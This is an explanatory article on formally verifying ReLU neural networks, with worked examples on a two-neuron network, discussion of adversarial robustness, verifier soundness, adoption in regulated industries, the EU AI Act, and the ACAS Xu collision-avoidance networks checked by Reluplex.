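# Verifying ReLU neural networks for use in high-stakes settings

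## ReLU networks and what it means to verify one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, each inner unit computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. ReLU networks are among the most common in machine learning, and researchers have trained them for tasks as different as detecting malware and setting the output of power stations.

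Verifying a ReLU network means proving that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range, or finding an input for which it does not. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces proofs about programs to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine always stops and returns the right factorial. Nobody can define "recognises a cat" as precisely as a factorial, so researchers prove narrower properties of neural networks, each stating something specific that the output must or must not do. Such proofs are feasible for ReLU networks because the function a network computes, however complicated, is made up of linear pieces.

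### Units, layers and regions

A ReLU unit has two states. When z is above 0 the unit is on and its output is z. When z is 0 or below the unit is off and its output is 0. Designers arrange the units in layers: the first hidden layer takes the network's inputs, each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and the output layer forms plain weighted sums, without the max. With a single hidden layer the whole network is

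y = V · ReLU(W x + b) + c

where the matrices W and V hold the weights, and b and c hold the constants, or biases.

For any given input, every hidden unit is either on or off. The list of these states is the input's activation pattern, and all the inputs that share one pattern form a linear region. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, written at the bank Wells Fargo, give a short argument for why the network is exactly linear there. Wherever a unit is off, they overwrite its row of W and its entry of b with zeros. For inputs in that region the overwritten layer produces the same values as the original one, and the max has nothing left to do. If D is the matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and zeros elsewhere, the network on that region is

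y = (V D W) x + (V D b + c)

which is a fixed set of weights times the input, plus a fixed constant. (Mathematicians would call this affine, because of the constant. The verification literature mostly says linear.)

Each unit contributes one linear inequality, z > 0 if it is on and z ≤ 0 if it is off. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities, so it is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon without dents.

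With more layers, the argument runs one layer at a time. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. Before the max, the first layer's units hold x1, x2 and −x2. Suppose that in both layers the top two units are on and the bottom one is off. The first layer then passes on x1, x2 and 0. The second layer turns these into x2 − x1, x2 and 0, and the output layer subtracts x2 from x2 − x1, which leaves −x1. This pattern holds when x1 > 0 and x2 > x1, so the network computes −x1 everywhere in that region.

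According to the same paper, authors use "linear region" in six different senses. Some definitions merge neighbouring regions that share a formula, and some ignore regions with no area, so the count for this small network ranges from three to seven. The finest definition, one region per activation pattern, is the natural one for verification because the zero-masking argument applies to each pattern separately.

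### A network small enough to solve by hand

The network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, has two hidden units and no bias terms. Each unit switches on or off along one diagonal of the input square, and the two diagonals divide the square into four triangles.

| Unit x1 + x2 | Unit x1 − x2 | Part of the square | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right-hand triangle | 2·x1 |
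| on | off | top triangle | x1 + x2 |
| off | on | bottom triangle | x1 − x2 |
| off | off | left-hand triangle | 0 |

Neighbouring formulas agree where the triangles meet. For instance, x1 equals x2 on the diagonal between the right-hand and top triangles, so 2·x1 equals x1 + x2. The output is therefore continuous across the diagonal, though its slope changes there.

The table is enough to find the network's largest output. A linear formula on a triangle always reaches its maximum at a corner, so only the corners need checking. At the corners of the right-hand triangle, y is 0, 2 and 2. At those of the top and bottom triangles it is 0, 2 and 0, and in the left-hand triangle it is 0 throughout. Checking these few points therefore shows that the maximum of y over the whole square, which contains infinitely many inputs, is 2. With more inputs there are too many corners to check one by one,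 but linear programming, a standard technique for optimising a linear formula under linear inequalities, finds the maximum in each region quickly.

Listing every region becomes impractical for larger networks. Xu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units, which has 2^20 conceivable activation patterns, slightly over a million. Only 91 of them occur in the input square, because most patterns would require inequalities that contradict one another. The count is also limited by having only two inputs, since 20 straight lines can cut a plane into at most 211 pieces. That maximum rises steeply as inputs are added. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even with one hidden layer, no efficient method can count the regions exactly unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

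Verification does not strictly require the count. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that finding an input that makes the network misbehave is an ordinary linear programming problem once that input's activation pattern is known, because every unit then follows a known linear formula. The hard part is finding the right pattern or showing that none exists. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes the problem as decidable and NP-complete. A procedure exists that always settles it, but every known procedure can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Working verifiers therefore try to rule out large groups of patterns at once.

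### Specifications and counterexamples

A proof needs a precise claim, called a specification, of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". Albarghouthi calls the condition on inputs the precondition and the condition on outputs the postcondition. For the two-neuron network, the specification "for every input in the square, y is at most 2" is true. If the bound is lowered to 1.5, the specification is false, because y is 2 at the input (1, 0). An input like this, which meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition, is called a counterexample.

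Many claims that look different reduce to one question, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) states as whether f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the set, where f is a network. For example, "y is at most 2" becomes "2 − y is at least 0", and the output layer can compute 2 − y because it is just another weighted sum.

A safety property is a specification that rules out a harmful output over a region of inputs that the application defines. In Albarghouthi's example, a robot's controller must not choose "right" when there is an obstacle to the robot's right. Somebody who knows the application has to write such a rule, and Albarghouthi argues that this is harder than proving that the network satisfies it. A proof covers only the rule as written, so it can miss cases that the rule's writer forgot.

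Specifying local robustness takes less knowledge of the application, which helps to explain why Albarghouthi calls robustness the most-studied property. Local robustness requires the decision to stay the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Distance is usually measured as the largest change in any single coordinate, so the inputs within distance r form a box. Linear inequalities describe this box, so the whole problem stays linear once the activation pattern is fixed. Wurm points out that ordinary straight-line distance loses this advantage because it gives a ball instead of a box.

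The two-neuron network can illustrate this too. Suppose the decision is to accept if y is at least 1. At the point (0.8, 0), y is 1.6, so the decision is to accept. Now let each input change by up to r. As long as x1 stays positive, y is at least 2·x1, because it equals 2·x1 in the right-hand triangle and x1 + |x2| in the top and bottom triangles, where |x2| is at least x1. The lowest output in this box of inputs is therefore 1.6 − 2r, on the left edge, where x1 is 0.8 − r. This is at least 1, so that every input in the box is accepted, exactly when r is at most 0.3.

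The decision at (0.8, 0) therefore stays the same under any change of up to 0.3 in each input, and 0.3 is the robustness radius of that point. At r = 0.31 the box includes (0.49, 0), where the output is 0.98 and the decision is "reject". The same network can have different radii at different points. It also accepts at (0.55, 0), but the radius there is only 0.05. A large radius does not show that the decision is correct, because a network can make the same wrong decision for an input and every input near it.

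### Why testing falls short of proof

A test runs the network on chosen inputs and checks the results. Suppose an engineer wrongly believes that the decision at (0.8, 0) holds for changes of up to 0.301. Since x1 cannot exceed 1, the box runs from x1 = 0.499 to x1 = 1, and every point in it with x1 between 0.499 and 0.5 leads to "reject". That region takes up about 0.2% of the box, so a hundred inputs drawn at random from the box will all miss it about four times in five. The calculation with 1.6 − 2r reveals the error because it covers the whole edge of the box.

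In practice, testers usually run attacks instead of drawing inputs at random. Attacks are searches that follow the slope of the network's output downhill toward a violation. They find counterexamples far more efficiently than random sampling, but they can still miss some. The strongest evidence of this comes from a yearly competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on it. One of the competition's problem sets consists of artificial networks in which the designers planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. If an attack finds no counterexample in such a network, that result gives no evidence about whether the specification holds.

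### Three answers, and two virtues

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "proved", "broken" (with a counterexample), or "unknown". A timeout counts as "unknown".

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A safety case requires soundness, and the competition's scoring reflects this. Ladner and colleagues list 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for "unknown", and a 150-point penalty for a wrong answer.

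A sound verifier can be incomplete, as the two-neuron network shows. Over the square, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can each reach 2, so the two units together can contribute at most 4. This bound is valid and requires no search, but it is too high because no single input brings both units to 2. A verifier that relied on this bound alone could not prove that y is at most 3. It would also find no counterexample, since y never exceeds 2, so it would have to answer "unknown". *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes completeness as the absence of false alarms. That description fits a verifier that can only accept or reject, because without completeness it will reject some networks that satisfy the property.

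The opposite failing, a "proved" answer that may be false, is more dangerous. SobolBox, one of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, samples the network, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports "proved" if none of them breaks the specification. Its developer rightly calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, since the true extremes may lie beyond anything the tool sampled. The organisers marked only two of its results as incorrect, but they usually learn that a "proved" answer is false only when another tool produces a counterexample.

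An outsider can check a verdict of "broken" more easily than a verdict of "proved". Anyone can run the network on a claimed counterexample, and the organisers did so. Accepting "proved" mostly means trusting the verifier's code, which can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

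Within these limits, the best tools now solve most of the competition's problems. α,β-CROWN, the winner, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. This success rate would not carry over to an arbitrary network, because a problem set enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it.

### Which networks the methods cover

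The reasoning with patterns and regions applies directly to any network built from linear pieces. The simplest case is a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, apply the same small set of weights to each patch of the image. Each output is still a weighted sum, so the verifier needs no new method. Max-pooling layers pass on the largest value in a group, and since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), they can be rewritten as a few extra ReLU units.

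The computation needed for an exact analysis depends on how many units can switch state inside the region under study, as Xu and colleagues found for their own method, so a network's size matters less than one might expect. One network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and consists of convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. The problems posed for it start with changes to a single pixel, and a small enough change leaves most units in the same state.

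Sigmoid units need additional methods because a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth S-shaped curve with no straight pieces, so no pattern of states makes the network linear. Wurm notes that with exponential-like functions it is unclear whether any procedure always settles the question. However, the verifier can leave out a sigmoid at the very end of a network, because it turns a score into a probability without changing the order of scores. For example, the probability is at least 0.5 exactly when the score is at least 0.

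*Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* reported in 2019 that complete methods had handled only networks with piecewise linear units. Developers have since extended some of these methods to curved functions by enclosing each curve between straight lines and splitting its input range wherever the fit is too loose. The same approach also applies to attention, the central operation in the transformers behind today's language models. Attention is harder still because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, then passes the results through exponentials. The transformers in the 2026 competition's image-classification set are therefore tiny, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers also replaced the standard layer normalization with batch normalization, which is a fixed linear rescaling after training.

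## Why these networks were held back, and the argument for verification

Xu and colleagues begin their paper on verification by claiming that ReLU networks "have seen limited adoption in risk-sensitive settings", which they connect to worries about robustness and interpretability. If they are right, a verifier that settled both worries would remove the main obstacle to using these networks in banks, aircraft and hospitals. But this claim about what organisations do and why has much less support than the paper's mathematics.

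### Where the claim comes from

The only work Xu and colleagues cite in support is another verification paper, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017). It makes the claim in the first sentence of its introduction, with no citation, survey or count of deployed systems. In the next sentence, it attributes this to the networks' reputation as black boxes whose behaviour nobody can predict, again without a citation. Its experiments compare verification algorithms and do not test either claim.

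The claim also changed between the two papers. Bunel and colleagues wrote about deep networks in safety-critical settings, with self-driving cars in mind. Xu and colleagues apply the claim to ReLU networks in risk-sensitive settings, which include banking. As bank employees, they may well have seen colleagues reject models for these reasons, but their paper reports no such case.

By 2026, papers usually opened differently. Ladner and colleagues begin by observing that organisations increasingly deploy deep learning, including in autonomous driving, and that these systems largely lack formal guarantees. Neither this statement nor the sentence from 2017 is a survey finding, but the newer one describes a different problem, in which people deploy these systems without proofs.

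### Small changes that flip a decision

The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry about robustness to a security question. In 2013 Battista Biggio, who also co-wrote the tutorial, and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by altering its input, and that finding the right alteration is a minimisation problem. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. They used the term "adversarial example" for an altered image that a person cannot tell from the original but that the network gets wrong. As a partial explanation, they noted that each layer can magnify the difference between two inputs, and they calculated very large upper limits on the total magnification.

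Brau and colleagues plot an example of this for one photograph and a standard 56-layer classifier. The winning class's score leads by a seemingly comfortable 10.2, but the lead falls to zero within a straight-line distance of about 0.07, measured over all the pixels together.

Small changes to the input can also alter a small network's answer. Xu and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 60 hidden units, trained in the ordinary way, on 50 test images. They let each pixel change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 11 of the 50 images, some change within that limit altered the answer. Their method is exact, so it also proved that no such change exists for the other 39.

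Researchers have proposed many defences, but Brau and colleagues report that these often hold up against known attacks only until somebody builds a stronger attack or tunes an old one better. The main approach today is adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst inputs an attack can find near each example. This gives no guarantee, because the attack can miss the worst input.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four-part attack, AutoAttack, on every model. The table gives the most robust model for each of three standard image sets, and the last column gives the highest recorded accuracy of any model without this kind of training.

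| Image set | Largest change per colour value | Correct under attack | Correct without attack | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted models may do better, but Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still give 74% as the state of the art for CIFAR-10. They also cite an estimate that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take on the order of 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the 74% model needed. All of these accuracy figures are upper limits, because a better attack could only lower them.

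Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The 2026 paper *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists two ImageNet classifiers that are right on 75.3% and 75.0% of unaltered images, but on 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack.

This matters more when the person supplying the inputs has a reason to look for adversarial changes, as a fraudster does, than when inputs are altered only by accident, for example by dust on a camera lens. Brau and colleagues note that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. In their 2023 overview, *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang give an example in which changing a single pixel makes a network read a red traffic light as green. They call the example arguably artificial, but potentially unsafe if the car has no fallback. They add that some modern cars have misread real traffic signs, including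 one on which somebody had altered the digit 3.

### Decisions that nobody can inspect

A ReLU network has an exact linear formula in every region, but it can still be called a black box because it has so many regions. An auditor could read the formula for one region and learn little about the others. In the digit classifier, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.05, Xu and colleagues sometimes had to search more than 10,000 regions around a single image before they found one with an adversarial example.

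Xu and colleagues note that users and auditors may want an explanation of a particular prediction, and may also want the model to respect what they already know, such as that a score should never fall when a certain input rises. This property is called monotonicity.

Several popular tools explain single predictions. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input to give each feature a share of the credit. Another tool, LIME, generates altered copies of the input and assumes that the network behaves linearly in that small neighbourhood. Both tools are heuristics, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang point out that their explanations lack robustness because a slightly different input can come with a different explanation even when the decision is the same. This makes the explanations harder for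 an auditor to rely on.

### What organisations have actually adopted

Finance gives the claim some support. *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of responding firms were already using AI. Firms ranked the safety, security and robustness of models as the biggest constraint other than regulation, which fits the robustness half of the claim quite well.

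The evidence for the interpretability half is weaker. In the same survey, 46% of firms said they were using AI that they only partly understood. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, which suggests that firms respond to their doubts more by keeping a person involved than by avoiding AI. However, the survey covers every kind of AI model, so it does not show how many firms use ReLU networks.

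Medicine fits the claim less well. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, where neural networks are the usual way to analyse images. The FDA does not require a formal proof about the network. It reviews test results, clinical studies where it thinks they are necessary, and very often a comparison with a device already on the market.

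Most of these devices assist a clinician, who can still make the high-stakes decision. But in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, and nobody had proved anything about the device's behaviour on all possible photographs. In the study, the device correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of patients without it.

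So the claim is false if it means that regulators keep neural networks out of high-stakes work until somebody supplies a proof. The two concerns may still help explain why organisations use the networks for narrow tasks, usually with a person checking, and with a second chance to catch a mistake. For example, the next screening may catch a case of eye disease that was missed. There is no such second chance in the last seconds before an aircraft collision, and learned networks remain rarest in flight-critical functions. Even there, it is hard to separate the effect of the concerns from that of approval rules, which expect engineers to trace each piece of software to a written requirement, something nobody can do for a single weight.

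### Other reasons for not using them

A bank may also avoid neural networks because another method predicts at least as well. Most lending data comes in tables, with a row for each customer and columns for things like income. In *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared neural networks with ensembles of decision trees on 45 data sets and found that the trees generally predicted better on medium-sized ones. If trees are better for the bank's data, a proof that a network is robust gives the bank no reason to switch.

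This explanation also casts doubt on the idea that opacity alone rules a model out. An ensemble of several hundred trees is also hard to read, and a small change in an input can flip its answer by crossing a threshold. But the advantage of trees may not last. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* that a transformer pretrained on artificial tables beat tree ensembles on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. Transformers are among the hardest networks to verify, though, so a bank that switched to one would not make verification easier.

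Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a closely related design, and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. He suggests that a firm might accept a loss of 2 points as a kind of insurance premium, but that a loss of 10 could make the model unusable. A company that rejects a robust model for this reason knows how to get one, but has decided that it would lose too much accuracy. A better verifier would measure the gain in robustness more precisely, but would not reduce the loss of accuracy.

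Missing standards are another plausible cause. Without an agreed standard, a firm that wants approval doesn't know what evidence will be enough and could spend years producing the wrong kind. I give this explanation a good deal of weight in aviation and less in medicine, where the FDA already had a process that could cover neural networks.

### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifetime. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must guard against attacks that include adversarial examples.

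Article 15 neither requires a proof nor sets a radius within which a decision must stay the same, so a provider could try to satisfy it with attacks, tests and a fallback system. A formal proof would be useful evidence, but the law leaves the amount of evidence required to technical standards.

The high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and safety components in the electricity supply. Aircraft come under separate aviation law. None of these duties applies yet. An amending law in force since July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

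### The argument in five premises

Kwiatkowska and Zhang make a different case for verification from the one about adoption. They argue that where an avoidable failure can cause harm, people should not trust a system's critical decisions without provable guarantees, and they point out that engineers already use formal verification for hardware and security protocols. The FDA's record does not refute this, because a regulator can approve devices without proofs and be wrong to do so. It does count against the prediction that proofs are what organisations are waiting for. That prediction depends on five premises:

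1. Concerns about robustness and interpretability are what block the use of ReLU networks in high-stakes settings.
2. Engineers can write these concerns as specifications.
3. Verifiers can prove the specifications for networks of a useful size.
4. The proof holds for the system as it runs.
5. The people who decide on deployment accept the proof.

If any of these fails, even a correct proof may not affect whether anyone uses the network. The adoption evidence already weakens the claim about what blocks use, because lack of robustness is one obstacle among several and its importance varies by industry.

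Robustness is easy to write as a specification, except for choosing the distance. The 8/255 in the table above is a convention among researchers, and an engineer would need a reason to think it matches the disturbances that affect a real camera.

Interpretability looks less promising, but parts of it can take the same form. In the two-neuron network, the coefficients of x1 in the four formulas are 2, 1, 1 and 0. None is negative, so raising x1 never lowers the output anywhere in the square. This proves that the network is monotonic in x1. It is not monotonic in x2, whose coefficient is 1 in the top triangle and −1 in the bottom one.

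Explanations can also come with proofs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods that look for a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. For example, the network accepts the point (0.8, 0) because y is at least 1. If x1 stays at 0.8 and x2 moves anywhere between −1 and 1, y never drops below 1.6, so x1 alone guarantees acceptance. Keeping x2 at 0 does not guarantee acceptance, since x1 = 0.2 would give y = 0.4 and a rejection. This kind of explanation cannot mislead an auditor about what the network does, but no verifier can determine whether x1 is a fair basis for the decision.

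Size is a more serious difficulty, at least for images. Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of validation images for which a verifier proves robustness. Its experiments follow recent practice by using a seven-layer convolutional network on small images. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods, another approach, the undisputed leader.

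Those methods avoid a separate verifier altogether. The designer builds the network so that its scores can change at most L times as fast as its input. For straight-line distance, Brau and colleagues give the guaranteed radius as

radius = (winning score − runner-up score) / (L · √2)

which takes a single run of the network to compute. This speed matters because proofs of local robustness for a thousand test images do not cover the image that a camera will take tomorrow, and Brau and colleagues consider verifiers too slow to check each new image as it arrives. A safety property avoids the problem by covering a whole region of inputs in advance. It is also easier to prove for a controller that reads a handful of sensors than for a network that reads thousands of pixels.

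Even a complete proof applies to a mathematical model of the network, whereas the running program rounds its numbers. The network may also be part of a larger system. Open-loop verification checks the network alone, while closed-loop verification checks it together with the system it controls over time. A controller can satisfy every rule about its individual outputs and still steer an aircraft into danger over a long series of outputs.

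Verification papers assume that decision-makers would accept a proof, but they offer less evidence for this than for their other premises. The FDA authorised IDx-DR based on results from 900 patients, and a proof about small changes to pixels would not have shown how often the device misses disease. An aviation authority might value such a proof more, but it would also want to know who wrote the specification and whether the specification covers everything that could go wrong.

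## Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, issues an advisory to turn. In an early prototype, 45 small ReLU networks choose the advisory. Researchers have tested new verifiers on these networks since 2017. Each network takes only five inputs, all physical quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can state safety properties for it directly.

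### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of possible collisions. ACAS X is a newer family of systems, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. The designers worked out in advance which advisory best balances the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of needless alerts, and stored the answers in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts this table at more than 2 GB and reports concern about fitting it into certified avionics hardware.

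They credit the solution to Julian and colleagues, who trained a neural network to approximate the table in 2016. Developers later replaced it with 45 smaller networks, which together need less than 3 MB, under 1/600 of the memory the table needs. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the smaller networks run about as fast as a table lookup and perform as well as the table in simulation.

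Two quantities determine which of the 45 networks runs: the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). The chosen network then takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
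- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers of 50 and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also produces an output for every input between them. Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work on the system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and argue that this cannot rule out faulty advisories for inputs nobody simulated.

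*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes shrinking the table with a data structure that reproduces every entry exactly. If the compressed table fits in the aircraft's memory and can be read fast enough, there is no need to prove that a network approximates the original well.

### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft, and requires that the advisory is not "clear of conflict". As inequalities, the precondition is

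1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

where a ψ of π (about 3.14) would mean exactly opposite headings. The postcondition is that at least one turn has a lower score than "clear of conflict".

Property 8 applies to a single network, the one for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation. The intruder is somewhere behind the aircraft and flying in nearly the same direction:

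0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

With so much time left, the network should either stop the turn or continue it gently, so the postcondition is that "clear of conflict" or "weak left" has the lowest score.

### How Reluplex searches

Katz and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex for these networks. Its name combines ReLU with simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programming. To check a property, Reluplex searches for a counterexample. For property 3, that is an input in the stated box for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the four turns. If no such input exists, the property is proved.

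Reluplex represents each hidden unit by two variables: b for the weighted sum that enters the unit, and f for the value that leaves it. Everything else about the network and the property is then a linear equation or inequality. The only nonlinear constraints are the links f = max(0, b), one for each unit. The search goes as follows:

1. Ignore the links, and use simplex to find values for all the variables that satisfy the linear constraints.
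2. Check the links. If they all hold, the values describe a real run of the network, so the input is a counterexample.
3. If a link is broken, repair it by changing b or f. This may break a linear constraint, in which case simplex has to fix that first.
4. If the same link has needed five repairs, split the problem into two cases. In one the unit is on (b ≥ 0 and f = b), and in the other it is off (b ≤ 0 and f = 0). Search each case separately.

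A case is closed when its linear constraints contradict each other. If every case closes, no counterexample exists.

The limit of five repairs is a number that worked well in the experiments. Splitting is the last resort because each split can double the work, and 300 units allow 2^300 combinations. Reluplex also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. If it finds that a unit's b can only be positive, the unit is on in every possible solution and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the units, the narrower ranges settled whether all the others were on or off.

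### The two-neuron network as a query

In the two-neuron network, b1 = x1 + x2, b2 = x1 − x2 and y = f1 + f2, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. An easy first query is whether y can reach 1.5.

Every variable starts at 0, so y is too small. Raising f1 to 1.5 satisfies the linear constraints but breaks the link between f1 and b1, which is still 0. To repair it, the search raises b1 to 1.5, for instance by setting x1 to 1 and x2 to 0.5. This makes b2 0.5 while f2 is still 0, so the search raises f2 to 0.5. All the links now hold, and the input (1, 0.5) gives y = 2, so the answer is yes. The search needed no splits.

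Now ask whether y can reach 2.5. Since b1 is at most 2, f1 is at most 2, and f2 must supply at least 0.5. But b1 is 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1, where b2 is 0, so the link for the second unit is broken. Raising b2 to 0.5 means lowering x2 to 0.5, which reduces b1 to 1.5 and breaks the first link instead. Each repair shifts the shortfall from one unit to the other. After a few rounds the search has to split:

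| First unit | Second unit | y equals | Largest y | Can y reach 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 | 2 | no |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 | no |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 | no |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | no |

All four cases are infeasible, which proves that y stays below 2.5 over the whole square. Reluplex would not need to check all four separately. When the first unit is off, y equals f2, which is at most 2, so Reluplex can rule out both of those cases without splitting on the second unit.

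### Why some queries take so long

Katz and colleagues also argued that verification is NP-complete, by showing how to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a ReLU network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of three-part clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause has at least one true part. Every known method for solving these puzzles takes exponential time on some of them.

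To build the network, write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. The example clause then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If all three parts are false, the sum in the inner brackets is 0 and the result is 0. If one or more are true, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0, and the result is 1. The output layer adds the results for all n clauses. The output can therefore reach n if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

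This only works if the inputs are really 0 or 1. With a = 0.5, the clauses "a or a or a" and "not a or not a or not a" would both give 1, although they contradict each other. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values by adding the expression

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for each input x, with ε a very small number, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 the expression is 0, so the requirement is met and the value is not excluded. The mistake is easy to fix. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at both ends and positive everywhere in between, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only the values 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange published a repaired proof in 2021, so the conclusion stands.

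The construction is also useful for finding bugs in verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe a problem set in the 2026 competition with 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable. Because the organisers know whether each puzzle is solvable, they can catch a verifier that reports a false proof.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. A network trained to approximate a smooth table of advisories is usually very different from a hard logic puzzle, so a verifier may handle it far faster than the worst case suggests.

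### What Reluplex proved, and how long it took

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. None of the other solvers solved more than three.

The ten properties were much harder. The table gives the total time for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

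| Property | Required behaviour | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, timeout for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | proved for 1, broken for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 8 hours |
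| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timeout for 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | broken for 1 | 11 hours |
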